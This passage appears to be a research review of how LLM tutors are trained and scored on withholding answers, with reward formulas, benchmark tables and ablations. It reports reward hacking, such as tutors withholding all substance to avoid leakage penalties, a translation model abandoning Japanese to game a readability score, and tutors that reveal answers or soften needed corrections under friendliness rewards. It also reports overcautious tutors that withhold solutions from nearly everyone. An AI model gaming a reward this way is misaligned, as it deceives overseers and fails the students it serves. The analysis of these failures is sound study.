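GPT-5 scores lower on safety than the three models above it, but it is the only one in the table that reliably treated students differently according to what they knew. Qwen3-80B withheld the solution from nearly everyone. When the student used a prompt designed to suppress refusals, it gave everyone the solution, scoring 0% on safety and 100% on helpfulness. The student's knowledge made no difference in either case. SocraticLM, a model trained specifically for tutoring, gave nearly everyone the solution even without such a prompt.

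Qwen3-80B's 1.1% came from continuing to question students who, by the benchmark's definition, had nothing left to learn from the problem. When it rightly withheld a solution from struggling students, 70.3% of its replies targeted a suitable missing concept. Questioning students who have nothing left to learn and asking a stuck student an empty question are different kinds of unhelpfulness, but both go with low leakage.

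### Declining to tell without declining to help

Researchers disagree about whether a tutor should simply give the answer to a student who knows the material. Zhao, Yu and colleagues argue that leading such students through questions wastes their time and frustrates them. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) takes almost the opposite view. Its tutor, built for two university courses on data structures, may give more help to students who have mastered less, and gives less to those who have mastered more so that they have to struggle productively.

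Neither rule suits every lesson. A student who needs a routine result on the way to something harder gains little from deriving it again, while a student doing a set exercise is there to practise. A tutor that follows one rule will lose points on a helpfulness score based on the other.

Pisan calls the tutor's task "refusal-under-knowledge". A frustrated student asks directly for a harmless answer that the tutor obviously knows, and the tutor must withhold it while staying warm and useful. This differs from refusing a dangerous request, where an assistant withholds something it shouldn't produce for anyone. Pisan argues that if the tutor refuses too often, students will go back to an ordinary chatbot that gives them the answer, so excessive blocking counts as a failure, not a cautious default.

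The system separates the decision about how much to reveal from the writing of the reply. It sorts help into eight levels, from encouragement with no new content to the full solution, which only an instructor can unlock. The levels in between include pointing to a relevant concept, asking a leading question about the next step, describing an approach in words and working through a different problem. For each message, ordinary program code sets a maximum level from the student's records without reading what the student wrote, so students can't raise it by pleading. If a draft reveals too much, the tutor usually rewrites it instead of refusing to reply.

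Pisan also found that a maximum based on mastery could be too strict. A student who shows faulty code may understand the concept but be unable to find the bug, and a low maximum would rule out any useful hint. In that situation the tutor is always allowed to go as far as describing an approach in words.

Before accepting a change to the system, Pisan requires that it meet four criteria:

- no solution code reaches the student in adversarial tests
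- the judge sends back at most 5% of replies to honest requests for help with code, and the system blocks none
- at least 95% of replies stay within the maximum level when students push for answers
- no student passes an exam by manipulating the system or because the grading fails

The tutor met all four criteria in tests with scripted students. A tutor that answered every message with encouragement and no new content would apparently meet them too, since it would never reveal code or exceed the maximum, and the judge would have no reason to send its replies back. The second criterion measures how often the safeguards interfere with help, not whether the student receives any.

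The real system is unlikely to behave like this, because one of its components proposes a teaching move for every message. Still, the criteria would be much stronger if they required a minimum level of help for honest requests, similar to the target level in the reward by Wei and colleagues.

### Judging help by the moment

Zhang and colleagues built the TutorMoments benchmark by having experienced teachers judge when a tutor should help. It draws on 462 transcripts of online lessons, almost all in maths, between 173 human tutors and 198 American children in grades 2 to 7. The 27 teachers looked for moments when the tutor made, or should have made, a choice between making the work easier and demanding more of the student. For each of 1,536 moments, several teachers described the situation, what the tutor did and how well it worked. A language model then turned their descriptions into labels.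 It labelled 738 moments as calling for scaffolding and 260 as calling for more rigour, such as asking the student to explain a correct answer.

In a test, the AI tutor reads the real lesson up to one of these moments and takes over. It writes three messages, and a simulated student replies after each of the first two. The scores are the share of scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolded, the share of rigour moments in which it pushed for rigour, and how often it avoided giving more help than needed.

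A tutor that said nothing of substance would get full marks on the last score and fail the other two. The benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues criticise lack this protection. For example, MathTutorBench's scoring model was trained to rate replies that scaffold above replies that give the answer away, and MRBench penalises tutors for revealing answers. MathTutorBench's model also produced the teaching scores in the λ sweep, where LearnLM scored highest although its student gained only 4.3 points.

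The models Zhang and colleagues tested often gave too much help and rarely pushed for rigour when the prompt only told them to tutor well. They adapted much better when the prompt explained the trade-off, but then relied on a fairly narrow set of moves. Macina and colleagues later ran 100 of the moments with newer models and a different simulated student. Claude Opus 4.8's scaffolding score rose from 0.83 with the plain prompt to 0.98 when the prompt described what the benchmark rewards, and its rigour score rose from 0.48 to 0.92. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rigour score rose from 0.31 to 0.83, while its scaffolding score hardly changed.

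These models can evidently push a student who is ready, but they don't by default. The improvement also shows how much a score can depend on telling the tutor what the test rewards. A tutor that follows a rubric may teach better, or it may just produce more of the moves the rubric counts.

The human tutors in the transcripts often gave answers too. Macina and colleagues report that in about 29% of their moves, the tutors told the student the answer or solved the problem alongside them. They conclude that human tutors are a poor standard for AI tutors and that good tutoring has to depart from this pattern. They may well be right, since the tutors were trained volunteers and college students. But the teachers found nearly three times as many moments that called for scaffolding as for rigour, and Zhang and colleagues count demonstrating a correct example as scaffolding, so some of the 29% may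 have been what the student needed. Only a breakdown by type of moment could show how much of it was excessive.

TutorMoments doesn't measure whether the student learned. In trial runs, the simulated students learned unnaturally well, even though each had a description of a real child's behaviour and misconceptions and could read the original lesson. Zhang and colleagues therefore use them only to keep the conversation going and score only the tutor.

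*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI tutors and found that studies often assess teaching quality but much more rarely measure what people learn. An intermediate option is to observe what real students do with a tutor's feedback. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) draws on 10,235 student code submissions from real classes and reports that measures of how students engaged with feedback revealed differences between AI tutors that ratings of teaching quality had missed. A judge might rate the tone of "Keep going!" highly even though the message gives a student little to act on.

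## Scoring several teaching qualities separately

A judge that gives one verdict on helpfulness can accept a tutor for its manner even if the student learned nothing. Scoring each teaching quality separately should make this less likely. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a maths tutor on eight scores: accuracy, leakage control (a high score means little leakage), completeness, cognitive load (whether the explanations are clear and short enough to follow), Socratic guidance, metacognition (whether the tutor gets students to explain and check their own reasoning), adaptivity and emotional support.

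Chang and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B and first trained it to imitate 193,000 dialogues in which a larger model taught a simulated student. They then trained this tutor with reinforcement learning, using eight dialogues per problem. The judge was a 32B model that they had trained on 803,000 examples scored by Gemini 3 Pro. It received the dialogue, the reference solution and the simulated student's profile.

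The judge's leakage rule is more permissive than the 2026 rule of Macina, Kapur and Sachan. The judge penalises a tutor who prematurely gives the answer, supplies key calculations or does the student's core reasoning. A direct explanation can be appropriate once the student has tried enough, remains stuck or explicitly asks for one.

In one dialogue that Chang and colleagues print as a good example, a student has to simplify $2\sqrt{28} - \sqrt{63} + 6x\sqrt{7}$, gets as far as $\sqrt{7} + 6x\sqrt{7}$ and wrongly combines the terms into $7x\sqrt{7}$. The tutor restates the correct expression, points out that both terms share the factor $\sqrt{7}$ and asks the student to factor it out. The student does, and reaches the right answer. But the tutor chose that step, and it never asked about the student's mistake of adding 1 and 6x to get 7x.

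### A gate for unfinished tutoring

A tutor can most easily avoid leaking the answer by ending the conversation early. The judge therefore decides whether the tutoring was complete, based on whether the tutor covered the necessary steps, dealt with the student's mistakes and helped the student reach the correct answer. If the tutoring was incomplete, all eight scores become 0. A tutor that only asks "What do you think you should do next?" gets no credit for being pleasant unless the student solves the problem anyway.

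This gate discourages withholding but not leakage, because a student who is told that x = 7 has also reached the answer. It may also help little on the hardest problems, because if all eight dialogues are unfinished, they tie on every quality and the tutor can't learn which one taught best.

There is some evidence from outside tutoring that, when one goal is much easier than another, rewarding the easier goal only when the harder one is met works better than lowering its weight. *GDPO* describes models trained with one reward for solving maths problems and another for keeping solutions short. They learned to write short solutions within about 100 updates, and their accuracy dropped at first. Halving the weight on length had little effect on how often solutions ran over the limit. When a 7B model earned the length reward only for correct solutions, its accuracy on a hard competition test rose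 from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of solutions over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### Normalising each score before averaging

Each of the eight qualities has one or more criteria. The program averages the criteria for a quality and rounds the result to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so that trivial differences don't affect training. It then compares the dialogues on each quality separately and averages the results:

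$$A_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the score of dialogue $i$ on quality $k$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the eight dialogues on the same problem. Ordinary GRPO adds the scores first, then normalises the total.

The order of these two steps can change which dialogue training favours. The table shows four invented dialogues about 3(x − 2) = 15, scored on only two qualities.

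| Tutor's behaviour | Guidance | Leakage control | Advantage if scores are added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks probing questions but supplies 3x = 21 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1.18 | +0.26 |
| Points at the bracket | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.51 | +0.58 |
| Gives a vague hint | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.17 | +0.25 |
| Explains most of the steps | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.52 | −1.09 |

The guidance scores vary about three times as much as the leakage scores (standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.10). When the program adds the scores before normalising them, the advantages follow guidance closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.17 for leakage control. The tutor that supplied 3x = 21 ranks first. With separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.64 and the tutor that pointed at the bracket ranks first. However, the vague hint also goes from slightly discouraged to encouraged, and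 is almost level with the probing questions.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved more generally in *MO-GRPO* that, if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage in GRPO is proportional to its standard deviation. Normalising each reward separately makes these correlations equal. They also trained models to translate English into accurate, readable Japanese. The readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward, and when the two were added together, one model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. It produced a simple English sentence instead, which scored 0.99 for readability.

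Separate normalisation would also cancel the penalty weight λ from the single-weight reward if λ multiplied the leakage scores before normalisation. Doubling every leakage score in a group also doubles their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. A developer who cares more about leakage has to apply the weight after normalisation. By default, Chang and colleagues weight all eight qualities equally, so a tutor can make up for scoring one standard deviation lower on leakage control by scoring one standard deviation higher on any other quality. The size of this trade-off in raw scores depends on how much the scores vary within each group.

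Weighting the scores equally may not give them equal influence either. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* that adding correlated scores counts the same information twice. Guidance, metacognition and adaptivity all reward a tutor for asking questions and responding to the student's reasoning. If these three scores rise and fall together, that one habit has three times the influence of leakage control.

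Bai and colleagues also found that a single dialogue can dominate a group, such as when the other seven tie on a quality. Rounding makes small differences less common but can also enlarge them. For example, raw scores of 0.81 and 0.79 become 0.9 and 0.7.

Some qualities can't sensibly be judged separately. In an example from *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a tutor asked a question and answered it in the same message. The judge model gave credit for scaffolding, but the human rater didn't, because the student had nothing left to work out. If leakage and guidance are scored separately, such a message can lose points for leakage but still earn points for guidance for the question it gave away.

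### What each step changed

Chang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and scored each resulting tutor. The table shows four of the eight scores, each out of 100. The scores come from PEARL's judge, the model that also supplied the reward in training.

| Version of the tutor | Leakage control | Guidance | Metacognition | Accuracy | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
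| Before training | 63.8 | 79.1 | 50.0 | 87.9 | 5.3 |
| After imitating example dialogues | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.9 | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 87.3 | 16.7 |
| Plus separate normalisation | 84.7 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 86.6 | 16.4 |
| Plus rounding | 84.7 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 88.4 | 15.0 |
| Plus a penalty for extra rounds | 89.3 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 6.9 |

Plain reinforcement learning improved guidance and greatly improved metacognition, but leakage control fell slightly. We would expect this if the scores that varied most dominated the total. The dialogues also more than doubled in length to 16.7 rounds, close to the test limit of 20. Longer dialogues give the tutor more chances to ask students to explain themselves, and extra rounds carried no penalty at this stage.

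Normalising the scores separately raised leakage control by 10.6 points and guidance slightly. The extra length could also explain the poor leakage score, but the dialogues stayed about the same length when leakage control improved. On these figures, guidance and leakage control were not in conflict at this point, and adding the scores before normalising them had held leakage control back.

Chang and colleagues report only one result for each version. They also added the parts in a fixed order, so the table can't show what the penalty for extra rounds would have done without separate normalisation.

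### A small penalty with a large effect

The last step reduced the average dialogue from 15.0 rounds to 6.9, although the penalty looks tiny. If $r_k$ is the rounded score, $\ell_k$ the lower edge of its bin, $N$ the number of rounds and $N_{min}$ the number in the shortest completed dialogue of the group, the new score is

$$\tilde{r}_k = \ell_k + (r_k - \ell_k) \times 0.98^{N - N_{min}}$$

A score of 0.9 belongs to the bin from 0.8 to 1. If the dialogue is six rounds longer than the shortest one, the score falls to 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.886, or about 0.889. The score never falls below 0.8, no matter how long the dialogue is, so on any one quality a long dialogue in a higher bin still scores above a short one in a lower bin.

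That protection can fail when the program averages the eight normalised scores. Suppose a group has only two dialogues. The longer one takes 12 rounds and scores 0.9 on every quality. The shorter one takes 6 rounds and scores 0.7 on guidance and 0.9 on the other seven. After the penalty, the longer dialogue is ahead by 0.189 on guidance and behind by 0.011 on each of the others, so its total is still higher, at 7.11 to 7.00. But normalising two different scores turns them into +1 and −1, however close they are. The longer dialogue gets +1 for guidance and −1 for each of the other seven, an average of −0.75, so training favours the shorter dialogue despite its worse guidance.

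This effect follows from Chang and colleagues' formulas, though they don't describe it. It should be common late in training, when most dialogues score near the top on several qualities and their scores on those qualities differ only because of length. It would explain why such a small deduction halved the length of the dialogues, and perhaps why guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6 and adaptivity from 93.9 to 90.7. Applying the length penalty once, to the final average, would test this explanation.

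The rise in leakage control from 84.7 to 89.3 is harder to interpret. The tutor may have become less likely to leak the answer in any given message, or it may have had fewer messages in which to leak it. The rise in accuracy is ambiguous in the same way. Scores per message would help separate the two explanations.

### Scores from another judge

A tutor trained on one judge's scores should get high scores from that judge, so Chang and colleagues also had a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the tutor before and after the full training.

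| Quality | PEARL's judge, before | PEARL's judge, after | Gemini 3.1 Pro, before | Gemini 3.1 Pro, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage control | 63.8 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 76.5 |
| Guidance | 79.1 | 88.6 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| Metacognition | 50.0 | 95.0 | 37.0 | 82.6 |
| Adaptivity | 81.2 | 90.7 | 60.9 | 73.5 |
| Accuracy | 87.9 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Average of all eight | 79.6 | 92.9 | 69.1 | 84.2 |

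Gemini gave the trained tutor lower scores on all of these, but leakage control improved even more by its scoring (35.4 points, compared with 25.5). That improvement is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of PEARL's judge. Guidance improved by 4.2 points by Gemini's scoring, less than half as much as by PEARL's judge. The two judges aren't fully independent, because PEARL's judge was trained on scores from an earlier Gemini model.

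Gemini scored only the starting model and the finished tutor, so the evidence that separate normalisation in particular improved leakage control comes entirely from the judge used in training.

### Teachers preferred a tutor that leaked more

Experienced teachers also compared complete dialogues by PEARL and five other tutors, without knowing which tutor was which. The table shows their preferences beside Gemini's scores. A preference below 50% means the teachers liked the other tutor better, with ties counted as half. PEARL scored 76.5 for leakage control and 84.2 on average.

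| Other tutor | Its leakage control | Its average score | Teachers' preference for PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.4 | 90.4 | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.6 | 85.7 | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before PEARL's training | 41.1 | 69.1 | 66.5% |
| MuduoLLM-14B | 33.6 | 52.7 | 79.5% |
| InnoSpark-plus-72B | 22.1 | 47.1 | 83.3% |

Teachers preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL, even though GPT-5.1 scored 25 points lower on leakage control. They liked it almost as much as Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 29 points higher than GPT-5.1 on that measure.

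The teachers may have cared more about other qualities. Gemini's judge rated GPT-5.1 well above PEARL on adaptivity (90.0 vs. 73.5) and guidance (85.5 vs. 77.3), and gave it a slightly higher average. In all five comparisons, teachers preferred the tutor with the higher average. This supports judging several qualities and suggests that a leakage score alone is a poor guide to what teachers want.

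GPT-5.1 may also have leaked less than the 51.6 implies. PEARL's own judge scored it 84.9, 33 points higher, whereas the two judges differed by only about 13 points on PEARL and on Gemini 3 Flash. Or GPT-5.1 may have given students information when they needed it, and the teachers approved. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could show teachers the messages that a judge flagged and ask whether the student needed that information. The teachers' preferences alone can't settle this or show which tutor's students learned more.

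### Judges that agree with teachers, and one that doesn't

In a separate test, two teachers compared 300 pairs of dialogues and settled their disagreements by discussion. PEARL's judge chose the same dialogue as the teachers in 82.0% of pairs. GPT-5.1 agreed with them in 78.3%, a difference of 11 pairs that could be due to chance. Qwen3-32B, which Chang and colleagues trained to create their judge, agreed in 54.7% before that training, so the training made a large difference.

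PEARL's judge agreed with the teachers on 94.3% of the dialogue pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored far apart, but on only 69.3% of the pairs that Gemini had scored nearly the same. Group-relative training often has to compare similar dialogues, because all eight dialogues in a group come from one tutor teaching the same simulated student. The 82.0% agreement rate may therefore overstate how reliable the judge is in training.

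The teachers' choices aren't a perfect standard either. In *PATS* (2026), a study of tutors that adapt to students' personalities, educators compared 200 dialogues. They preferred the adaptive tutor overall, but their agreement on individual pairs was low (below 0.2, where 0 is chance). A ranking based on many comparisons can still be sound when the individual choices are unreliable. If teachers settle their disagreements through discussion, each pair gets a single label, but that label doesn't show how uncertain they were.

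The reward model from the MathTutorBench benchmark matched the teachers' judgments in only 50.7% of pairs, which is about chance. It did no better when the dialogues were far apart, at 50.4%. The teaching scores in the λ sweep come from this model.

But *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) trained this model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for the different task of ranking two possible replies at the same point in a conversation. Its training data favoured replies with more of the desired features, such as a Socratic question or a probe of the student's understanding, and marked down replies containing part of the solution. In the test, the model chose between a novice teacher's reply and an expert's revision of it, and picked the expert's in 84% of 482 cases. The novices tended to correct mistakes by giving the answer, so the model could have made many of these choices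 just by preferring questions to answers.

Ranking whole dialogues requires more than judging single replies. A tutor can ask a good question in every message and still repeat itself without making progress, or never return to the student's original mistake. A model trained on single replies hasn't been trained to detect these problems. The result with PEARL's dialogues therefore doesn't contradict the 84%, but it is evidence against using the model's score to measure tutoring in general, as researchers still do. *Sherpa* (2026) describes the benchmark's tests of tutor replies as the ones that most directly measure teaching quality, and reports that training raised its tutor's scaffolding score from 33.1% to 72.0%. That increase is good evidence that the individual replies changed in style, but weaker evidence that the tutoring as a whole improved.

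### When friendliness suppresses corrections

Rewarding a tutor for being supportive can also lead it to withhold corrections. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for groups of medical students discussing simulated patients. In early experiments, rewards for friendliness made the tutor too agreeable, and it sometimes softened or omitted its correction when a student drew a dangerous medical conclusion.

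The tutor also learned to leak answers when He and colleagues rewarded it for the group eventually reaching the correct diagnosis. It revealed the diagnosis before the students had examined the evidence. Maths tutors took the same shortcut when their reward depended only on the student's final answer.

The final reward is the sum of several criteria, each scored from −2 to +2, that cover the structure of the output, the tutor's analysis of each student and of the group, and medical accuracy and safety. One criterion scores whether the tutor's message is an open question to the group instead of a statement or an answer. No criterion measures whether the group reached the diagnosis, so most of the tutor's incentive to reveal it is gone.

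For the most serious failures, He and colleagues added a veto. If the tutor scores below zero on medical facts, patient safety or the required output format, the program discards the other scores and sets the reward to −15, which is lower than any total possible without the veto. Good questions and a kind tone therefore can't make up for unsafe advice. Disclosure doesn't trigger this veto, but Macina, Kapur and Sachan do apply a gate to disclosure.

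The veto applied to 8–12% of responses early in training and to fewer than 2% later. These figures include both dangerous advice and badly formatted output, so they don't show how quickly the tutor learned to be safe. He and colleagues tested the veto's effect more directly by removing it. On one set of medical cases, a judge model's score for professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10, while the score for teaching strategy hardly changed (8.33 and 8.30). Results were similar on a second set of cases.

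He and colleagues also tested corrections directly by planting a mistake in one simulated student's instructions. Across 300 cases, the trained tutor got the student to admit the error and correct it in the next turn 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for GPT-4o. Real students may be less willing to accept correction.

A large veto penalty can make differences in teaching quality count for less, much as a large λ does. Suppose seven of eight responses score 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the eighth is vetoed and gets −15. The vetoed response has an advantage of −2.56, and the advantages of the best and worst of the others differ by only 0.80. Without the vetoed response, they would differ by 3.00. If each response independently has a 10% chance of triggering the veto, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one vetoed response. At 2%, the share falls to 15%, so the tutor can learn more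 about teaching once it has mostly stopped making critical mistakes.

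## Testing the student on a new problem without the tutor's words

Penalties and vetoes discourage tutors from giving away the answer, but they don't remove the underlying incentive to do so. Macina and colleagues tried to remove it by testing the student on a new problem. Their EDUARDO tutors earn reward when the student improves on that problem, which it has to solve without seeing anything the tutor wrote.

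### The argument for a masked test

In the λ sweep, telling raised the success score because the student could copy the answer in the final test. If the test uses a new problem, such as 4(x − 3) = 20, copying the old answer, 7, doesn't help. But the new problem takes the same steps, so if the tutor has written out a full solution, the student can still swap in the new numbers.

In the masked near-transfer test, Macina and colleagues therefore also hide the tutor's messages. The student sees "(hidden)" in place of each one and can read only what it wrote itself. The tutor can then raise the score only by getting the student to write down reasoning that also works on the new problem.

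The new test removes the reward for telling the student the answer but doesn't penalize it, so a tutor that already tends to explain may keep doing so. The training therefore also uses two gates, one for handing over the solution and one for correctness. Since telling no longer raises the success score, nobody should need to tune the gates to offset that incentive.

The least realistic step is hiding the tutor's messages, because it assumes students learn nothing from being told. Macina and colleagues cite research that people retain far less of what they read passively than of what they produce themselves, but they still retain some of it. A pupil who is told that the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket may well remember it. This test therefore probably undervalues a good explanation, which the 2025 test overvalues.

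### How new the new problems are

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the test problems by rewriting existing maths problems with different numbers or a different story. It then solved each new version in a fresh conversation, and the researchers kept the version only if the two answers matched. The student model attempted each original and each variant 16 times. The researchers discarded variants that the student solved more than 75% of the time, or whose solve rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points. This left 8,671 pairs. The student solved 28.9% of the originals and 28.0% of the variants on average.

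Some variants are very close to the original problem. In one pair, the student has to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and then of 34,034. These numbers are 5 × 17,017 and 2 × 17,017, so they share the factors 7, 11, 13 and 17. A student whose notes list the factors of the first number already has most of the answer to the second, even if the tutor dictated the list. In another pair, the student has to count the triangles with an even perimeter that have two sides of 5 and 2,008, and then those that have two sides of 7 and 2,024. The student has to apply the method again, because the lengths it counted for the first problem don't help with the second.

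### Gain, discount and gates

The student's success on the new problem before tutoring is $p_{pre}$, and its success afterwards is $p_{post}$. Both are shares of 16 attempts. The gain is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{post} - p_{pre}}{1 - p_{pre}} & \text{if } p_{post} > p_{pre} \\[2ex] p_{post} - p_{pre} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the normalised gain, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. If the student goes from 0.25 to 0.55, it has improved by 0.30 out of a possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.4.

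Physics teachers have long used normalised gain to compare classes, and *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) lists its known flaws, one of which is that losses have no lower limit. For example, a fall from 0.75 to 0.50 would count as −1. Macina and colleagues avoid this by leaving losses unscaled, so the same fall counts as −0.25. But scaling the gains still gives luck more weight on easy problems. One extra correct answer out of 16 adds 0.07 to the gain if the student started at 0.06, but 0.25 if the student started at 0.75.

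A length discount then reduces positive gains when the tutor writes too much. For a message of $t$ tokens (words or parts of words) and a budget of $T$, the discount is

$$d(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \le T \\[1ex] \dfrac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{t - T}{T}\right)^2} & \text{if } t > T \end{cases}$$

The budget is 150 tokens for what the student sees and 512 for the tutor's private reasoning. A visible message of 225 tokens gets a discount factor of 0.8, and one of 300 tokens gets 0.5. The program averages these factors over all messages, separately for visible text and private reasoning, and multiplies the two averages to get γ. Longer messages get more weight in each average, so short filler messages can't offset a long one.

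The full reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta \cdot \gamma & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if both gates pass and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails} \end{cases}$$

Each gate uses the majority of three verdicts from the judge model. If each verdict had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good dialogue, the two gates together would reject about 1.4% of good dialogues, compared with 19% for the four single verdicts in the earlier example. Three verdicts from one model on the same dialogue aren't independent, so the true improvement is smaller.

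### A telling dialogue and a guiding dialogue

Suppose the student has expanded 3(x − 2) = 15 as 3x − 2 = 15. A guiding tutor asks what else in the bracket the 3 multiplies, and the student writes, "The 2 as well, so 3x − 6 = 15 and x = 7." A telling tutor explains the whole solution in 225 tokens. The student replies, "Oh, the 2 as well, so 3x − 6 = 15 and x = 7," and the tutor closes with a 25-token remark.

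The two conversations look almost the same with the tutor's messages hidden. Suppose the student's solve rate on 4(x − 3) = 20 rises from 0.25 to 0.55 after either conversation.

| | Guiding tutor | Telling tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised gain | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Length discount (γ) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Reward without the gates | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Reward with the gates | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Without the gates, telling the student the solution lowers the tutor's reward by only 0.07. This is a length penalty, which a tutor could avoid by giving the solution in under 150 tokens. If the student had replied "Thanks, that makes sense", it would have had only its own mistake to read during the test, and telling it the solution probably wouldn't have raised the tutor's reward much. The mask therefore works only if the student doesn't write the explanation out.

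The fixed reward of −0.2 for giving away the answer can also rank dialogues in the wrong order. If the student's score falls from 0.50 to 0.25 after an honest attempt to guide it, the accepted dialogue earns −0.25, so giving away the answer would have earned more. This can happen only when the student starts above 0.2, which rules it out on the half of the training variants where the student starts at 0.19 or below.

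Apart from the length discount, the formula has the same shape as the hard variant in the λ sweep, with λ = 0.2, so a leak never pays if the judge catches it. What the masked test changes is the payoff from leaks that the judge misses. In the earlier example of a harder problem, the student succeeded 90% of the time after telling and 10% after guiding. If the judge misses a fraction $m$ of leaks, telling earns more under the hard variant when

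$$0.9m - 0.2(1 - m) > 0.1$$

This is true once the judge misses more than 27% of leaks. If telling and guiding lead to the same positive gain, as in the table, telling earns less on average unless the judge misses every leak. An imperfect judge should therefore do less damage under the masked test.

### Removing one part at a time

To see what each part did, Macina and colleagues retrained the 4B tutor without the gates, without the new problem and without hiding the tutor's messages. They tested every version on 494 problems, always hiding the tutor's messages. The teaching quality scores in the table are a Gemini model's ratings from 1 to 5. The last column shows how often MathTutorBench's reward model scored the tutor's reply above a human teacher's reply at the same point in a MathDial conversation.

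| Version of the 4B tutor | Gain, new problem | Gain, tutored problem | Leakage | Teaching quality | Beats human reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% | 3.66 | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 0.38 | 61% | 2.80 | 65% |
| Tested on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 0.40 | 47% | 2.72 | 56% |
| Tutor's messages left visible in training | 0.24 | 0.39 | 13% | 3.18 | 65% |

The 13% in the last row comes from a run in which 27% of the tutor's messages were empty and 40% of dialogues broke off at the length limit. Macina and colleagues therefore mark the run's results as unreliable, and the 13% doesn't count as a success.

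Removing the gates doubled leakage, but the student gained about as much as before. Macina and colleagues conclude that only the gates penalized telling, while the masked test did not. Leakage per message is consistent with this. The untrained 4B model leaked in 12.7 dialogues for every 100 visible messages, the tutor trained without gates in 9.8, and the full version in 3.9. Training without the gates seems to have changed the leakage rate relatively little. The run removed both gates at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the leakage gate. The correctness gate's ban on dictated speech may also have prevented some leaks.

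A less favourable explanation for the equal gains is that the test may be barely sensitive to what the tutor does. Much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, and the gains with competent tutors all fell between 0.19 and 0.29. If the test is this insensitive, almost any tutor behaviour, including good teaching, will appear not to reduce the student's gain. The version tested on the tutored problem had the lowest teaching rating of the four, yet its student gained just as much.

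It is also possible that telling and guiding are equally good for this student. The student model doesn't change during a dialogue, so all it can "learn" is the text in view. A line copied from the tutor helps it as much as the same line reached by its own reasoning. People may remember something better because they worked it out, which is half of the assistance dilemma, but no test of a fixed language model can detect that benefit.

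Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing the dummy tutor that only says "Go on" with one that gives a complete solution. If both tutors' students gained the same amount on the masked test, the test would be failing to detect the tutor's contribution. If the students who received the solution gained more than the dummy tutor's students, and as much as students with a guiding tutor, giving the solution would be helping students without being penalized.

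The version tested on the tutored problem gives evidence on whether the conflict comes from measurement. It had both gates, yet it leaked in 47% of dialogues, compared with 31% for the full method. The full method differed only in the test problem, and its gain was no lower. The version tested on the tutored problem probably leaked more because an answer in the student's notes is useful again when the test repeats the same problem, so leaks that the judge misses can raise the reward. But this tutor's gain on the tutored problem, which it was trained on, was only 0.03 higher than the full version's, so the extra leaks added little reward. Each version had only one training run, so some of the difference in leakage could also be variation between runs.

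### Results by model size

Macina and colleagues used the same settings for four sizes of tutor. All the tutors, trained or not, had instructions not to state the answer or name the method too early.

| Tutor | Gain, new problem | Gain, tutored problem | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 0.10 | 0.11 | 17% |
| EDUARDO-4B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 9B, untrained | 0.22 | 0.35 | 23% |
| EDUARDO-9B | 0.25 | 0.47 | 25% |
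| 14B, untrained | 0.19 | 0.20 | 98% |
| EDUARDO-14B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 27B, untrained | 0.22 | 0.44 | 9% |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.29 | 0.46 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 0.21 | 0.41 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, untrained | 0.24 | 0.46 | 7% |

The figures for the three smaller untrained models are unreliable because many of their messages were empty or their dialogues were cut short.

Training clearly reduced leakage only in the 14B model, where leakage fell by 66 points. With that model, the student's gain on the tutored problem more than doubled, while the gain on the new problem stayed about the same. The untrained 14B model gave away nearly every solution, so its student may have written little that was useful once the tutor's messages were hidden.

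This drop is also notable because a gate provides no training signal when every dialogue in a group fails. If each of the 16 dialogues in a group independently had a 98% chance of leaking, about 70% of groups would contain no accepted dialogue at the start of training. The tutor still improved, presumably because the failures clustered on certain problems or because the training judge was more lenient than the test judge.

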